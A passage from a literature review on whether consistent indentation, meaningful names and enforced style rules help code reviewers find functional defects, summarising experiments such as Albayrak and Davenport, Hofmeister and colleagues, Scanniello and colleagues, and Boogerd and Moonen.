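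The same reasoning applies to predictability. The bugs that Ray and colleagues' model rated as unlikely were written by people, not by the model. An AI model writes code largely from continuations that it rates as likely. The same model, or another with similar training, may therefore rate its mistakes as likely too, and a search for unlikely lines would then find fewer of them.

Reviewers can still compare an agent's code with code from other authors. Suppose the repository also contains 200 older calls by human programmers, all with the check. The statistic would not help much, because 200 checked calls out of 240 give a score of −3.4. A reviewer who noticed that every old call had the check and every new one lacked it would probably be suspicious. But the 40 calls in the diff all agree with one another, so the reviewer would have to look outside the diff to notice the difference.

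Contradictions are another clue that doesn't depend on what most of the code does. Engler and colleagues searched for code that used a memory address and only afterwards tested whether the address was empty. In such code, either the test is pointless or the earlier use is unsafe. The search found 102 bugs in Linux, with only four false positives. It also caught the fragment that programmers had copied to 20 places, because the fragment contained this contradiction.

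The 40 calls are consistent with one another but conflict with the line `return None` in `total_price`, which may be in a file that the diff doesn't show. A reviewer who opened that file could find the defect, but would have to compare two distant pieces of code, as with Baum and colleagues' delocalized defects. A linter with a rule that callers must check the result could report all 40 calls, because it would compare each call with the rule rather than with the other calls.

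## Does consistent layout help readers find defects?

Bad indentation makes code slower to read and easier to misread, and in one experiment students who reviewed badly indented code found fewer defects. There is no good evidence that the choice between sensible layouts, such as indenting by two spaces or four, matters. Most of the relevant experiments measured how well people understood code, not how many defects they found, so they are only indirect evidence about reviewers.

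### Six planted defects

Albayrak and Davenport (2010), in *Impact of Maintainability Defects on Code Inspections*, came close to testing this question directly. They gave 88 first-year students about 100 lines of Java containing six functional defects. The students had two semesters of programming experience and had never inspected code, but they received some training just before the experiment. Each student reviewed one of four versions, three of which also contained naming flaws, indentation flaws or both. The study counted any misuse of spaces as an indentation flaw, even within a line.

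| Flaws added | Students | Functional defects found (of 6) | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23 | 2.22 (37%) | 5.61 |
| 10 in naming | 22 | 2.32 (39%) | 4.73 |
| 10 in indentation | 19 | 1.79 (30%) | 4.74 |
| 4 in indentation, 6 in naming | 24 | 1.63 (27%) | 6.96 |

Students whose code had indentation flaws found 25% fewer functional defects than the rest, detecting about 28% of them rather than 38%. Indentation accounted for only about 5% of the variation in students' scores, and naming flaws made no detectable difference. A drop of ten percentage points would matter in practice, but it is much smaller than the one Fregnan and colleagues found. When they moved the file containing the discount defect from first to last, detection of that defect fell by 25 points.

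Distraction from the functional defects probably doesn't explain the result. The students also had to report the naming and indentation flaws, so those with a messy version had 16 problems to find instead of six. But the students with ten naming flaws did slightly better than those with clean code, despite having just as many extra problems to report.

The difference between versions might be due to chance. If indentation had no effect, a difference this large would still turn up about 4% of the time, and Albayrak and Davenport ran four such tests. They also seated students by course section, so the assignment of versions was not fully random. The number of defects each student found per unit of time did not differ by a statistically significant amount between versions, so the experiment doesn't show an effect on detection speed.

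The false positives are harder to interpret. Albayrak and Davenport report a 47% increase when code had both kinds of flaw, but that compares the last row of the table with the second. The increase over clean code is 24%. Students also reported more false positives in clean code than in code with only one kind of flaw. Perhaps students who looked for bad names and spacing and found none started to report code that was fine.

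The flaws were lapses scattered through a short program, so this is closer to a test of consistency within a file than most indentation experiments are. The paper doesn't show the code, though. A line indented as if it belonged to the `if` above it could easily hide a defect, but a stray space in the middle of a line is unlikely to, so the result might come entirely from a few misleadingly indented lines.

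In 1976, Shneiderman and McKay found no clear effect of indentation when they asked people to find and repair a bug in each of two programs, one indented and one unindented. *Program Indentation and Comprehensibility* (Miara, Musselman and colleagues, 1983) reports that indentation seemed to help more in this experiment as programs became more complex, but the differences were not significant.

### Two spaces, four spaces or none

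To test comprehension, Miara and colleagues gave 86 people a two-page Pascal program on paper, indented by zero, two, four or six spaces per level, and 20 minutes to answer a quiz about it. Scores were highest with two spaces, at 7.5 out of 10 for experienced programmers and 6.0 for novices, compared with 6.3 and 4.5 without indentation. Half of the novices and 62% of the experienced programmers who received the unindented program spent much of their time marking its blocks by hand.

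Miara and colleagues recommended two to four spaces of indentation. They found that depth mattered somewhere between zero and six spaces, but not that two spaces were better than four. Six spaces made some lines wrap, partly because of the paper's width. Participants rated the six-space programs the easiest but scored better with two spaces, so here again developers' opinions are a poor guide to what helps them.

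Bauer, Siegmund and colleagues (2019), in *Indentation*, tried to reproduce the finding in Java and could not. Their participants worked out the output of four 17-line programs, one each with indentation of zero, two, four and eight spaces. They answered correctly 73% of the time without indentation, 68% with two spaces, 77% with four and 55% with eight. Median times ranged from 85 to 98 seconds. None of these differences was statistically significant, and eye tracking showed no reliable difference in effort.

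The experiment by Bauer and colleagues is weak evidence that indentation makes no difference. Because of a software bug, only 22 of the 39 participants saw the programs in random order, and the researchers analysed only those 22. They estimated that they would have needed 304 people to have a good chance of detecting a small effect.

### What indentation lets a reader skip

Morzeck, Hanenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Indentation in Source Code*, suspected that difficult algorithms in earlier experiments had hidden the effect of indentation. They wrote programs made up almost entirely of nested `if` statements and print commands, then asked ten students and ten professional developers what each program would print. Participants took an average of 134 seconds to reach the correct answer without indentation and 48 seconds with it. The clock kept running after a wrong answer, so these averages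 include time lost to mistakes. A Shape of Code blog post, *Indented vs non-indented if-statements*, reanalysed the data with a different statistical model and found a similar drop, from 122 seconds to 44.

A follow-up experiment tested whether indentation helps because it shows readers what they can skip. Its 27 participants, students and professional developers, each read 90 computer-generated programs and said what number each program returned. Every condition was just the word `true` or `false`, so participants only had to find the right branch. Here is a smaller program of the same kind.

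```java
if (false) {
    if (true) {
        return 3;
    } else {
        if (false) {
            return 8;
        } else {
            return 5;
        }
    }
} else {
    return 7;
}
```

The program returns 7. Someone reading the indented version sees that the first condition is false, looks straight down to the `else` at the same depth, and reads the `return` below it. These are three steps in the experimenters' model.

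Without indentation, all three `else` lines start at the left margin.

```java
if (false) {
if (true) {
return 3;
} else {
if (false) {
return 8;
} else {
return 5;
}
}
} else {
return 7;
}
```

The reader now has to match each `if` with its `else` to find the one that belongs to the first `if`. The model adds two steps for every `if` inside a branch that could have been skipped:

```text
extra steps = 2 × (number of ifs in skippable branches)
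```

This example has two such `if`s, so the unindented version takes 3 + 4 = 7 steps. If the first condition were `true`, the reader would go through the first two `if` lines to `return 3` in either version. There would be nothing to skip, so under the model, indentation wouldn't help.

| Extra steps predicted | Time without indentation, relative to indented code |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.75 times |
| 2 | 2.10 times |
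| 4 | 2.45 times |

On average, unindented programs took 2.13 times as long. The gap grew with the amount of skippable code, as predicted, but a gap also appeared in the first row, where none was predicted. The experimenters then changed the model to count skipped `return` lines too, which would add three steps in the example. This removed the discrepancy, but they devised the change after seeing the results and checked it on the same data. When they analysed each participant separately, the growth in the gap was statistically clear for only 13 of the 27.

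Participants gave the wrong answer for 17% of unindented programs and 3% of indented ones. These errors matter more for code review than how long participants took, because a reviewer who follows the wrong branch may overlook a defect or report one that doesn't exist.

A reader who only has to say what a program returns can skip every branch that doesn't run, but a reviewer has to check those branches too, because any of them could contain a defect. Skipping helps reviewers most when they check one case at a time. For example, someone reviewing the discount code in Fregnan and colleagues' experiment might work out what a customer at membership level 2 pays by following only the lines that apply.

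### Why the experiments disagree

| Experiment | Layouts compared | Task | Answers analysed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miara and colleagues | 0, 2, 4 or 6 spaces | Quiz on a program of 102 statements | 86 quizzes | Highest scores with 2 spaces, lowest with 0 |
| Bauer and colleagues | 0, 2, 4 or 8 spaces | Work out the output of 17-line programs | 88 | No significant difference |
| Morzeck and colleagues | Indented or not | Work out the output of nested `if`s | 240 | 179% longer without indentation |
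| Follow-up | Indented or not | Work out the result of nested `if`s | 2,430 | 113% longer without indentation |

Differences between the tasks probably explain most of the disagreement. Bauer and colleagues' programs contained loops, so participants had to track changing values through several rounds, and there was little code to skip. In the follow-up experiment, participants took 4.6 seconds with indentation and 8.1 without on programs with no extra steps. A saving of 3.5 seconds would be almost invisible in Bauer and colleagues' data, where a typical answer took about a minute and a half and the middle half of the times spanned 35 seconds or more.

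The number of answers also matters, and Bauer and colleagues had only 22 for each indentation depth. Miara and colleagues had about as many people per depth, but their program was six times as long and more deeply nested, so its readers may have relied more on indentation.

The two experiments with large effects compared indented code with unindented code, a choice most projects don't face. Editors indent code automatically, and a Python program with its indentation removed usually won't run. The experiments therefore strongly support indenting code, but they don't show that one depth is better than another.

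### When the indentation is wrong

Reviewers are more likely to see code with uneven or misleading indentation. *A Systematic Literature Review on the Impact of Formatting Elements on Code Legibility* (Oliveira, Santos and colleagues, 2022) includes two experiments on this. The review narrowed 4,914 documents to 15 papers that compared ways of formatting the same code.

In one of them, Furman and colleagues asked 42 Pascal programmers to read sorting programs with normal indentation, no indentation or random indentation. A tool showed them one line at a time. People looked at each line for longer when the indentation was random than when it was normal or absent. This is good evidence for consistency itself, because normal and absent indentation are both consistent. However, random indentation is messier than what two programmers with different habits would produce, and reading time doesn't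 measure how many defects people find. The review is inconsistent about whether random indentation also reduced the number of questions people answered correctly.

Something similar can happen by accident when some lines start with tabs and others with spaces, because editors display tabs at different widths. Code that lined up on its author's screen may look jumbled on the reviewer's. A commenter on the Shape of Code post who had maintained code like this concluded that it doesn't matter whether people use tabs or spaces, as long as they're consistent.

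Misleading indentation can hide a defect as well as slow a reviewer down. In this Java fragment, only members are supposed to get a discount and free shipping.

```java
if (isMember)
    discount = 10;
    shipping = 0;
```

Java ignores indentation, and an `if` without curly braces controls only the next statement, so every customer gets free shipping, although the layout suggests otherwise. Langhout and Aniche had 132 novice developers predict the output of small programs, some of which contained this kind of misleading layout. Oliveira, Santos and colleagues report that the odds of a misreading were about 56 times as high with the misleading layout as without it. If 5% of readers misread the normal version, for example, about 75% would misread the misleading one.

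When braces marked the end of the `if` block, the same misleading indentation had no significant effect on answers. Yet more participants called the version with braces confusing (73%) than the version without braces (57%), which did mislead people.

A formatter would move `shipping = 0;` to the left margin. A reviewer could then see that it applies to everyone, but might not realise that this was a mistake. The original indentation suggested that the author meant the line to apply only to members, and the formatter erases that clue. A linter that compares indentation with program structure could report the contradiction if it runs before the formatter.

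### Which rules have support?

Oliveira, Santos and colleagues reviewed 15 papers containing 27 comparisons of formatting choices, 17 of which found a significant difference. Those 17 results are weaker evidence than they seem, because several came from surveys of what programmers prefer. Five of the papers were at least 30 years old, and none of the 15 had participants find and fix bugs. The review excluded four-page papers, which is probably why it doesn't include Albayrak and Davenport's.

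Indenting code to match its structure is the layout convention with the best support. It helps people read code faster and more accurately, and the experiment with six planted defects suggests that readers find fewer defects when the indentation doesn't match the structure.

Reasonable evidence also supports putting braces around the body of an `if` even when it contains a single statement. Gopstein and colleagues found that 73 programmers made more mistakes about what C and C++ code did when the braces were missing, and Langhout and Aniche found the same in Java. Morzeck and colleagues found no overall effect of braces on reading time, though their participants rated programs with braces as less demanding. The braces may therefore prevent misreadings without making reading faster. Google's Java style guide calls for them, while the Linux kernel's guide recommends leaving them out.

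Other popular rules are based on opinion. The case for keeping lines under 80 characters comes from one survey of 55 students and seven professionals. Most of these 62 people also preferred to put the symbol or word that opens a block on its own line, as did most of the 30 programmers in a 1992 survey. Two surveys, including the 62-person one, favoured putting each statement on its own line, and a third found no clear preference. Shape of Code suggests being careful with such answers because developers tend to like whatever indentation the people around them used when they first learned a language.

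A few rules look arbitrary on present evidence. The survey of 62 people found no preference between two and four spaces, or for and against blank lines between related instructions. A survey of programming teachers rated spaces around operators and between arguments as unimportant for understanding code. These results don't prove that the rules are useless. Most studies in the review were too small to detect modest effects, and only two of the 15 papers considered whether they had enough participants. (The review's one outright contradiction, between `totalPrice` and `total_price`, concerns how names mark word boundaries.)

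In *Typographic style is more than cosmetic*, Oman and Cook (1990) tested a more radical layout that arranged programs like books, with a preface, a table of contents and chapters. Students who read these programs answered more questions correctly than students who read conventional layouts. But the format also included comments and navigation aids, so the gain can't be credited to spacing alone. None of the five style guides that Oliveira, Santos and colleagues examined recommends this format.

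An arbitrary rule can still help reviewers if everyone follows it. Bauer and colleagues mention that shared guidelines are supposed to make it easier to compare and merge versions of code. Suppose a contributor changes ten lines of a 300-line file, and their editor also changes the whole file's indentation from two spaces to four. Unless the reviewer's tool hides changes in spacing, the diff shows nearly all 300 lines as changed. Baum and colleagues found much lower detection rates in large changes than in small ones, so a reviewer could easily miss a defect in the ten edited lines. A formatter that everyone uses prevents this, whichever indentation depth the project has chosen.

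## Do consistent, meaningful names help readers find defects?

Experienced programmers find a functional defect in a short piece of code somewhat faster when its names are meaningful. Experiments haven't shown that they find more defects, and when people repaired faults in whole programs, full-word names had no clear advantage over abbreviations. A misleading name may be worse than a meaningless one. Researchers have studied the effects of meaningful names far more often than those of consistent names.

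### A login that checks the wrong thing

The function below should let people log in only if they type the right password.

```python
def f(a, b):
    c = g(a)
    return c == a
```

Nothing in the last line looks wrong. To see the defect, a reader has to find out that `g` looks up a password and remember that `a` is a user name, although the unused `b` is a clue. Full-word names make the same function easier to check.

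```python
def log_in(user, password):
    saved_password = load_password(user)
    return saved_password == user
```

The last line now compares a password with a user name, which makes no sense in a login function, so a reviewer can spot the defect from that line alone.

Hofmeister, Siegmund and Holt (2018), in *Shorter identifier names take longer to comprehend*, use a similar example to explain why meaningful names might help. Words remind readers what the code is about, so a mismatch stands out. But there was also a plausible case for short names, because people remember lists of short words more easily than lists of long ones. Programmers might therefore keep track of more variables if each name were a single letter.

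### Faster searches in short functions

Hofmeister and colleagues compared the two effects by giving 72 professional C# developers six functions of 15 lines each. Three contained a functional defect, and three contained a syntax error, such as a missing bracket, which stops a program from running. For each kind of fault, every developer saw one function with full words as variable names, one with abbreviations and one with single letters. The researchers abbreviated words by a mechanical rule, which turned `request` into `rqs`, and assigned the single letters in alphabetical order. Comments at the top of each function explained what it should do and what each variable meant.

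The median developer found functional defects 21% faster when names were full words than when they were single letters, and 13% faster than when they were abbreviations. Naming style accounted for only about 2% of the variation in speed. It had no detectable effect on how quickly developers found syntax errors, which suggests that full words help people understand code rather than see what is on the page. Developers also went back to the explanatory comments more often when names were single letters, apparently because they had forgotten what the letters stood for.

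This experiment measured how quickly developers found defects, not how often they found them. Hofmeister and colleagues excluded anyone who failed to find a defect in three attempts, so everyone in the analysis found every defect. Any failures caused by single-letter names would therefore be missing from the data. Van der Werf, Hermans and colleagues (2024) cite the experiment as evidence that bugs are "easier to find" when names are words, but it can only show that developers find them faster.

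In *Descriptive Compound Identifier Names Improve Source Code Comprehension*, Schankin, Berger and colleagues (2018) tested whether names of several words help more than single words. Their 88 participants, many of them students, looked for defects in Java classes of 27 lines. One class was meant to convert names with underscores into camel case, the style of `totalPrice`, but it called a function that made the first letter of each word lowercase instead of capitalising it. That function was named `lowercase` in one version and `lowercaseFirstLetter` in the other.

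Participants found functional defects about 30 seconds (14%) faster with the longer names, a difference that only just reached statistical significance. The number of wrong attempts, this experiment's closest measure of false positives, did not change. Participants with at least seven years of programming experience took an average of 160 seconds with longer names and 208 with short ones. Less experienced participants gained little, though Schankin and colleagues caution that their analysis doesn't establish a difference between the two groups.

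Here too, the analysis left out people who failed. Of the 187 who started, 26 needed more than three attempts at a defect and 28 took more than ten minutes over one, though some people may be in both groups. Comparing failure rates between the kinds of name would have given some evidence of how names affect the detection rate.

Schankin and colleagues also cite two field studies with conflicting results. Butler and colleagues found the best code quality, as measured by the bug-finding tool FindBugs, where names had two to four words. Aman and colleagues found that developers fixed more bugs in functions whose local variables had multi-word names. Longer names might be more common in difficult code, or, as Schankin and colleagues suggest, bugs in the code with short names may have gone unnoticed.

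### No clear difference in whole programs

In *Fixing Faults in C and Java Source Code*, Scanniello, Risi and colleagues (2017) ran four experiments in which a total of 100 people tried to repair faults in working programs, such as an address book and a hotel booking system. Each person worked in two sessions, one with full-word names in the code and one with abbreviated names. Each session used different code, about 800 to 1,400 lines long, with six planted faults. The researchers removed all comments but supplied a report describing the symptoms of each fault. Participants could run the programs and use a debugger, a tool for stepping through a program as it runs.

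The effectiveness score combines *R*, the share of the planted faults that a person repaired correctly, and *P*, the share of that person's repairs that were correct.

```text
effectiveness = 2 × P × R / (P + R)
```

Someone who tries to repair four of the six faults and succeeds with three has a *P* of 0.75 and an *R* of 0.5, which gives a score of 0.6.

| Participants | Minutes with full words | Minutes with abbreviations | Effectiveness with full words | Effectiveness with abbreviations |
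|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49 undergraduates (C) | 73 | 78 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| 19 master's students (C) | 39 | 38 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| 16 master's students (Java) | 48 | 46 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| 16 novice professionals (Java) | 48 | 50 | 0.57 | 0.55 |

Scanniello and colleagues found that using full words instead of abbreviations in names made no statistically significant difference to students' time, effectiveness or efficiency (effectiveness divided by minutes). The students nevertheless agreed that abbreviations made the faults harder to fix. In an inspection experiment, Albayrak and Davenport also found no detectable effect of naming flaws on the number of functional defects that students caught.

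Wilson (2021), in *Abbreviated vs. Full-Word Identifier Names*, weighed Hofmeister and colleagues' result against Scanniello and colleagues' and judged the issue "not worth worrying about". That advice is reasonable for someone choosing between `number` and `num`, but too broad if it also covers names like `rqs`.

### Why the results differ

Comments can't explain why the two studies disagree. Hofmeister and colleagues' participants could look up the meaning of every variable in a comment, while Scanniello and colleagues' participants had only the code. Names should therefore have mattered more in Scanniello and colleagues' study, but it was Hofmeister and colleagues who found a difference.

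A better explanation is that the abbreviations in Scanniello and colleagues' programs were fairly easy to guess. Most programmers could guess that `mobNum` stands for a mobile number, while a name like `rqs` is harder to work out. When participants later tried to expand the programs' abbreviations, they got an average of 77% to 95% right, depending on the experiment, though they left many blank.

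Single letters can be informative too if programmers agree on what they mean. In *Meaningful Identifier Names*, Beniamini, Gingichashvili and colleagues (2017) found that programmers strongly associate certain letters with certain uses, such as `i` with a loop counter. Their experiments found no significant difference between how well people could modify code with single-letter names and code with longer names. Hofmeister and colleagues assigned letters alphabetically, so readers couldn't rely on these associations, and their single-letter code was probably harder to read than most real code with short names.

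The tasks also differed in ways that would make names matter less in whole programs. A participant who knew from a report that the address book cut off the ends of email addresses could enter an address, watch what happened and trace the program to the fault. *Towards a Cognitive Model of Dynamic Debugging* (2025), a study of 28 people, divides debugging into understanding the task, locating the fault, editing, compiling and interpreting the output. If names mainly speed up reading, they save a smaller share of the total time when people also spend time on the other activities.

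Reviewers often judge a diff without running the code, so their task is closer to that of Hofmeister and colleagues' participants. But those participants knew that each function contained exactly one defect, and Scanniello and colleagues' participants had a description of every fault, whereas reviewers usually have neither kind of information.

Experience may also matter. The developers in Hofmeister and colleagues' study had a median of 14 years' programming experience, while Scanniello and colleagues studied students and recent recruits. In Schankin and colleagues' study, the more experienced half of the participants gained most, which fits this explanation. However, the fastest developers in Hofmeister and colleagues' study were the least affected by naming style.

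The results may also conflict less than they seem to. In all four of Scanniello and colleagues' experiments, average efficiency was higher with full words, by 11% to 38%. This could be chance, and average times were not consistently shorter. But the figures are compatible with a true advantage of 13%, which is what Hofmeister and colleagues found for full words over abbreviations. An advantage of that size would be hard to detect because people's times varied so much, with standard deviations of 15 to 33 minutes.

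### Working more methodically

Scanniello and colleagues suggest another reason abbreviations did so little harm. They watched six professional developers try to fix two real faults in JGraphT, a Java library of about 6,000 lines. Three worked with full-word names and three with abbreviated names.

The developers who saw abbreviated names read enough of the code to understand its overall structure and seemed to plan their changes before making them. Those who saw full words relied more on skimming and guessing. The methodical approach didn't take longer. If this is typical, good names might make reviewers faster but also less careful, and the two effects could cancel out, leaving the detection rate unchanged.

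Three developers per version are too few to establish that. All three developers whose code used full words fixed the first fault, compared with two of the three whose code used abbreviations. Nobody completely fixed the second. Two of the developers with abbreviations overlooked relevant code that was on their screens, as did one with full words, so working methodically didn't always mean noticing more.

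### When a name hides the fault

A meaningful name helps only if it is accurate. Suppose each record in the login system's `accounts` table contains a user name followed by a password.

```python
def log_in(user, password):
    saved_password = accounts[user][0]
    return saved_password == password
```

Python counts from 0, so `accounts[user][0]` is the user name, not the password. Anyone who types a user name into both boxes can log in. As before, the function compares a password with a user name, but now the last line looks correct. A reviewer who trusts the name `saved_password` has no reason to check how the records are arranged. If the variable were called `c`, the reviewer would have to find out what it contained and might notice the mistake.

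In *Meaningless Variable Names* (1994), a programmer describes being misled by a variable name he had chosen only minutes earlier. In a job interview, he was asked to write a function that trimmed spaces from the end of a piece of text. He called a variable `length` but, for convenience, made it point to the last character, so its value was one less than the length.

Misleading names also turn up in widely used software. In *Effects of Variable Names on Comprehension* (2017), Avidan and Feitelson asked nine professional developers to explain what six functions from popular Java libraries did. Some developers saw the original variable names, while others began with single letters instead. In three of the six functions, the original names made no significant difference to how long people took to understand the code, which Avidan and Feitelson attribute to poor and even misleading names. *Does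 Code Structure Affect Comprehension?* (2021) cites this work as evidence that a misleading name can be worse than a single letter. The experiment had only nine participants and no defects to find, so it is at best suggestive about code review.

In *Measuring the Impact of Lexical and Structural Inconsistencies on Developers' Cognitive Load*, Fakhoury, Roy and colleagues (2020) asked 25 students to find the one bug planted in each function they read. The functions were 30 to 40 lines long. In some versions, names and comments contradicted the code. For example, one function searches for the first match and doesn't set anything, but they renamed it `setFirstIndexOfAny` and changed its comment to say that it finds the last match. Other versions had poor structure, including bad indentation, names with no capitals to separate words, fewer comments and extra statements.

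| Version | Attempts | Bugs found | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17 | 76% | 3 min 21 s |
| Contradictory names and comments | 20 | 65% | 5 min 13 s |
| Poor structure | 20 | 55% | 4 min 3 s |
| Both | 18 | 44% | 4 min 57 s |

Participants in this experiment could give up, so the detection rate could vary, unlike in the experiments of Hofmeister and Schankin. The students' detection rate was 11 percentage points lower when names and comments were contradictory, but with about 20 attempts per version, that difference could easily be chance. They also took 56% longer on average. Some of the extra time may have come from the comments rather than the names. Six participants said they had searched for a condition that a comment described but the code didn't contain.

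The students wore a headband that estimated mental effort from changes in blood oxygen at the front of the brain, while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. Contradictory names and comments significantly increased the estimated effort. The increase was greatest at the contradictions but extended to the rest of the function, so a misleading name may also leave a reviewer with less attention for nearby code.

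But greater mental effort isn't a reliable sign that someone will miss a bug. Participants found the smallest share of bugs in the version with both kinds of problem, but their measured effort didn't increase significantly. Four students showed less effort on that version than on the original, and all four failed to find the bug. Fakhoury and colleagues suggest that effort may stay low when someone can't understand the code well enough to work through it.

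### Camel case, underscores and consistent words

Style guides often cover the form of names in more detail than their meaning. Researchers have compared the two common ways of joining words, camel case (`totalPrice`) and underscores (`total_price`), and have not found either to be clearly better. Binkley and colleagues found in a set of studies with 150 participants that camel case made beginners faster and more accurate, while style affected experienced developers less, according to a summary by Scanniello and colleagues.

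Familiarity may explain why other experiments disagree. Hofmeister and colleagues note that in earlier work by Binkley and colleagues, people used to camel case recognised such names faster. They add that Sharif and Maletic also found better comprehension when the code matched participants' experience, and that training reduced the effect of style without eliminating it. Which style works better may therefore depend on the participants. This modestly supports using one style throughout a project, whichever it is. But these studies measured recognition and comprehension, so they don't show that reviewers miss more defects when a project mixes the two styles.

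Using the same word for the same thing could matter more, because programmers often search for names. In the JGraphT study, developers working on code with abbreviated names searched for full words, which made relevant code harder to find. Similarly, if a shop's code used `basket`, `cart` and `bskt` for the same thing, a reviewer who found a fault in how the code handled a `basket` might search for that word and miss the same fault where the code used the other names.

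A rule that only asks for descriptive names may not lead to better names. Alpern and colleagues found that telling people longer names were better did not improve the names they chose. Names improved when people learned a three-step method: decide which concepts the name should include, choose a word for each, and decide how to combine them. Other people judged the quality of the names, so the experiment doesn't show that the better names helped anyone find defects. A project could make the second step more consistent by agreeing on one word for each concept.

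Scanniello and colleagues downloaded programs that mixed full words and abbreviations, then rewrote each one into two uniform versions. They could have tested consistency directly by adding a third group to work on the original programs.

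## Do projects that enforce style rules get better reviews or fewer defects?

Field studies haven't shown that enforcing style rules helps reviewers find more functional defects. A fair share of review comments are about style, and tools could handle some of them, but the studies of style enforcement counted rule violations, not bugs. Two studies that compared rule violations with bugs found that, for most rules, violations didn't predict where the bugs were.

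### How much of review is about style?

In February 2014, a Microsoft developer submitted a class that worked correctly but had parameters called `res` and `str`. A reviewer asked for clearer names, and the developer changed them to `queryResults` and `queryStrings`. Allamanis, Barr and colleagues read 1,093 discussion threads from 169 Microsoft code reviews for *Learning Natural Coding Conventions* (2014) to find out how common such requests were.

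| Subject of the feedback | Share of threads | Share of reviews with such feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Any coding convention | 18% | 38% |
| Naming | 9% | 24% |
| Formatting | 2% | 9% |

The first row includes the other two. Formatting, the easiest part to automate, made up only about a ninth of the feedback on conventions.

The share of threads about conventions may overstate the time spent on them, since a comment about a missing space takes seconds to write. If every thread took equally long, an hour of reviewing would include about 11 minutes on conventions, including about one minute on formatting. Based on Baum and colleagues' regression, reviewers who spent all 11 minutes looking for defects instead would find less than one additional defect, and they would find less than 0.1 of a defect in the minute that a formatter saves.

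Reviewers of open-source code seem to comment on layout about as often. In *Understanding Code Understandability Improvements in Code Reviews*, Oliveira, Santos and colleagues (2024) classified 2,401 review comments from 363 Java projects. They found that 42% asked for code that was easier to understand, a category that also covers documentation and error messages. They looked closely at 323 such comments that developers had acted on, and 26 (8%) were about spacing. If that sample is typical, spacing accounts for roughly 3% of all review comments.

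Oliveira and colleagues contrast these requests with two of the opinion surveys on layout, which found no significant difference between spacing conventions. There is no good evidence that the 26 comments helped anyone read the code.

Some requests probably reflect local taste. One reviewer asked an author to replace an `if` statement with a one-line conditional expression to make the code more readable, and a reviewer on another project asked for the opposite change for the same reason. Each request may have made its project more consistent, but together they provide little evidence about which form is easier to check.

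### What could a tool take over?

Oliveira and colleagues went through the 1,315 rules of four popular linters and judged that these rules could have flagged 89 of the 323 understandability problems (28%). The linters could have caught 68% of the formatting problems but only 10% of the bad names, mostly ones with the wrong capitalisation. If the 28% holds across the whole sample, linters could have flagged the problems behind about 12% of all review comments.

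That estimate is generous in one way, because it allows for any configuration of each linter. *How do Developers Improve Code Readability?* (Dantas, Rocha and Maia, 2023) found that the code-checking tool SonarQube detected only 26 (7%) of 370 readability improvements from pull requests. But some projects in the larger sample may already have used linters. Reviewers would never have seen the problems those linters caught, so the sample would understate how much work linters save.

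Fixed rules can't determine whether `queryResults` is a better name than `res`, but software that learns from a project's existing code can make a reasonable guess. Allamanis and colleagues built such a tool in 2014. When it offered suggestions for half of the names in a project, its top suggestions included the developers' own choice 94% of the time. It made no suggestion where the project had no clear naming convention. Today's language models can probably replace more of reviewers' comments about names than the linters in these studies could.

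### Do style checkers free reviewers to find bugs?

Tufano and colleagues' experiment gives some reason to doubt that enforcing style rules improves reviews. Developers who received a ready-made list of problems saved no time and found few other problems themselves.

Ueda, Ihara and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of Coding Style Checker on Code Review*, analysed 228,099 patches (proposed changes) to OpenStack, an open-source cloud computing platform whose developers used Pylint, a style checker for Python. They compared problems that Pylint could flag with problems that only a reviewer could catch, and counted how often each patch author repeated the same type of problem.

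| Type of problem | Authors who introduced it once | Authors who introduced it ten or more times |
|---|---|---|
| Badly formed name (Pylint) | 37% | 8% |
| Badly indented continuation line (Pylint) | 45% | 3% |
| Changed letters, as in a new name (reviewer) | 9% | 49% |
| Changed spacing (reviewer) | 10% | 43% |

Ueda and colleagues suggest that style checkers may help authors learn to avoid problems, which would spare reviewers from repeating the same comments. The comparison is weak evidence for this because the reviewer categories are much broader than Pylint's. They cover any small edit of the right type between the submitted patch and the merged one, so they turn up far more often. Patches with changed letters, a reviewer category, outnumbered those with badly formed names, a Pylint category, by nine to one. Authors were bound to repeat such a common category more often.

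Some of the edits may not have been about style. Another reviewer category was a changed number, such as `foo = 0` becoming `foo = 1`, which could easily be a bug fix.

A project can also run a linter and still merge many patches that break its rules. Of the 2,517 patches that contained a name that broke Pylint's rules when they were submitted, 1,406 (56%) still contained one when they were merged.

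Reviewers don't seem to enforce conventions thoroughly either. *Does code review really remove coding convention violations?* (2020) examined 16,442 review requests from four projects in the Eclipse open-source community. Violations accumulated as the code grew, even though reviewers had looked at the changes. In 1,268 requests where violations disappeared, only a minority of the violations were removed because a reviewer had pointed them out. If developers remove most violations without a reviewer's comment, a tool that removes them instead will save reviewers less time than the number of violations suggests.

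Code review seems to bring code closer to a project's existing patterns. *Does Code Review Promote Conformance?* (2021) reports that, across 27,736 OpenStack patches, code followed recurring patterns more closely after review than before. Accepted patches also conformed more than abandoned ones, possibly because conforming code is better. But experienced contributors probably know both the project's style and what it needs, and reviewers may be quicker to accept code that looks familiar.

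None of these three studies measured functional defects found during or after review. Ueda and colleagues excluded the Pylint messages that indicate functional problems. The conformance study does not show whether conforming patches are even quicker to review. The claim that automated style checks free reviewers to find more bugs is therefore plausible but untested in these projects.

### Do faults turn up where code breaks the rules?

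Another way to test style rules is to look for bugs on the lines that break them. Boogerd and Moonen (2008) did this in *Assessing the Value of Coding Standards* with MISRA C, a set of 141 rules that a group of British car-industry companies wrote for safety-critical software. Most of the rules discourage risky C constructs, so MISRA C is closer to Google's rules against error-prone code than to a spacing guide.

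Boogerd and Moonen applied the rules to the history of a driver that let phones receive television, which had about 91,000 lines of C. The chip maker NXP had developed it without enforcing a coding standard, so the violations were still there to study. For each rule, they calculated how often a violation was on a line that developers later changed or deleted to fix a fault.

```text
hit rate = violations on lines later changed to fix a fault / all violations
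```

Fault fixes touched 17% of all lines in the project's history, so a rule was more useful than picking lines at random only if more than 17% of its violations were on those lines. Of the 72 rules that the code broke at least once, nine did significantly better than random. For 29 rules, none of the violations were on lines that developers changed to fix a fault.

Even nine may be too many, because four of those rules had only two violations each, with one of the two on a fixed line. Two lines picked at random would include at least one fixed line 31% of the time (1 − 0.83²), so those four results could easily be due to chance.

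In *Evaluating the Relation Between Coding Standard Violations and Faults* (2009), Boogerd and Moonen repeated the analysis on a larger and more mature component of NXP's television software. This time 10 of 88 rules did better than chance, and about half had a hit rate of zero. The table shows the results for five rules in the two projects, and an asterisk marks those that Boogerd and Moonen judged better than chance. The figures for the television component cover only files that developers changed during the study.

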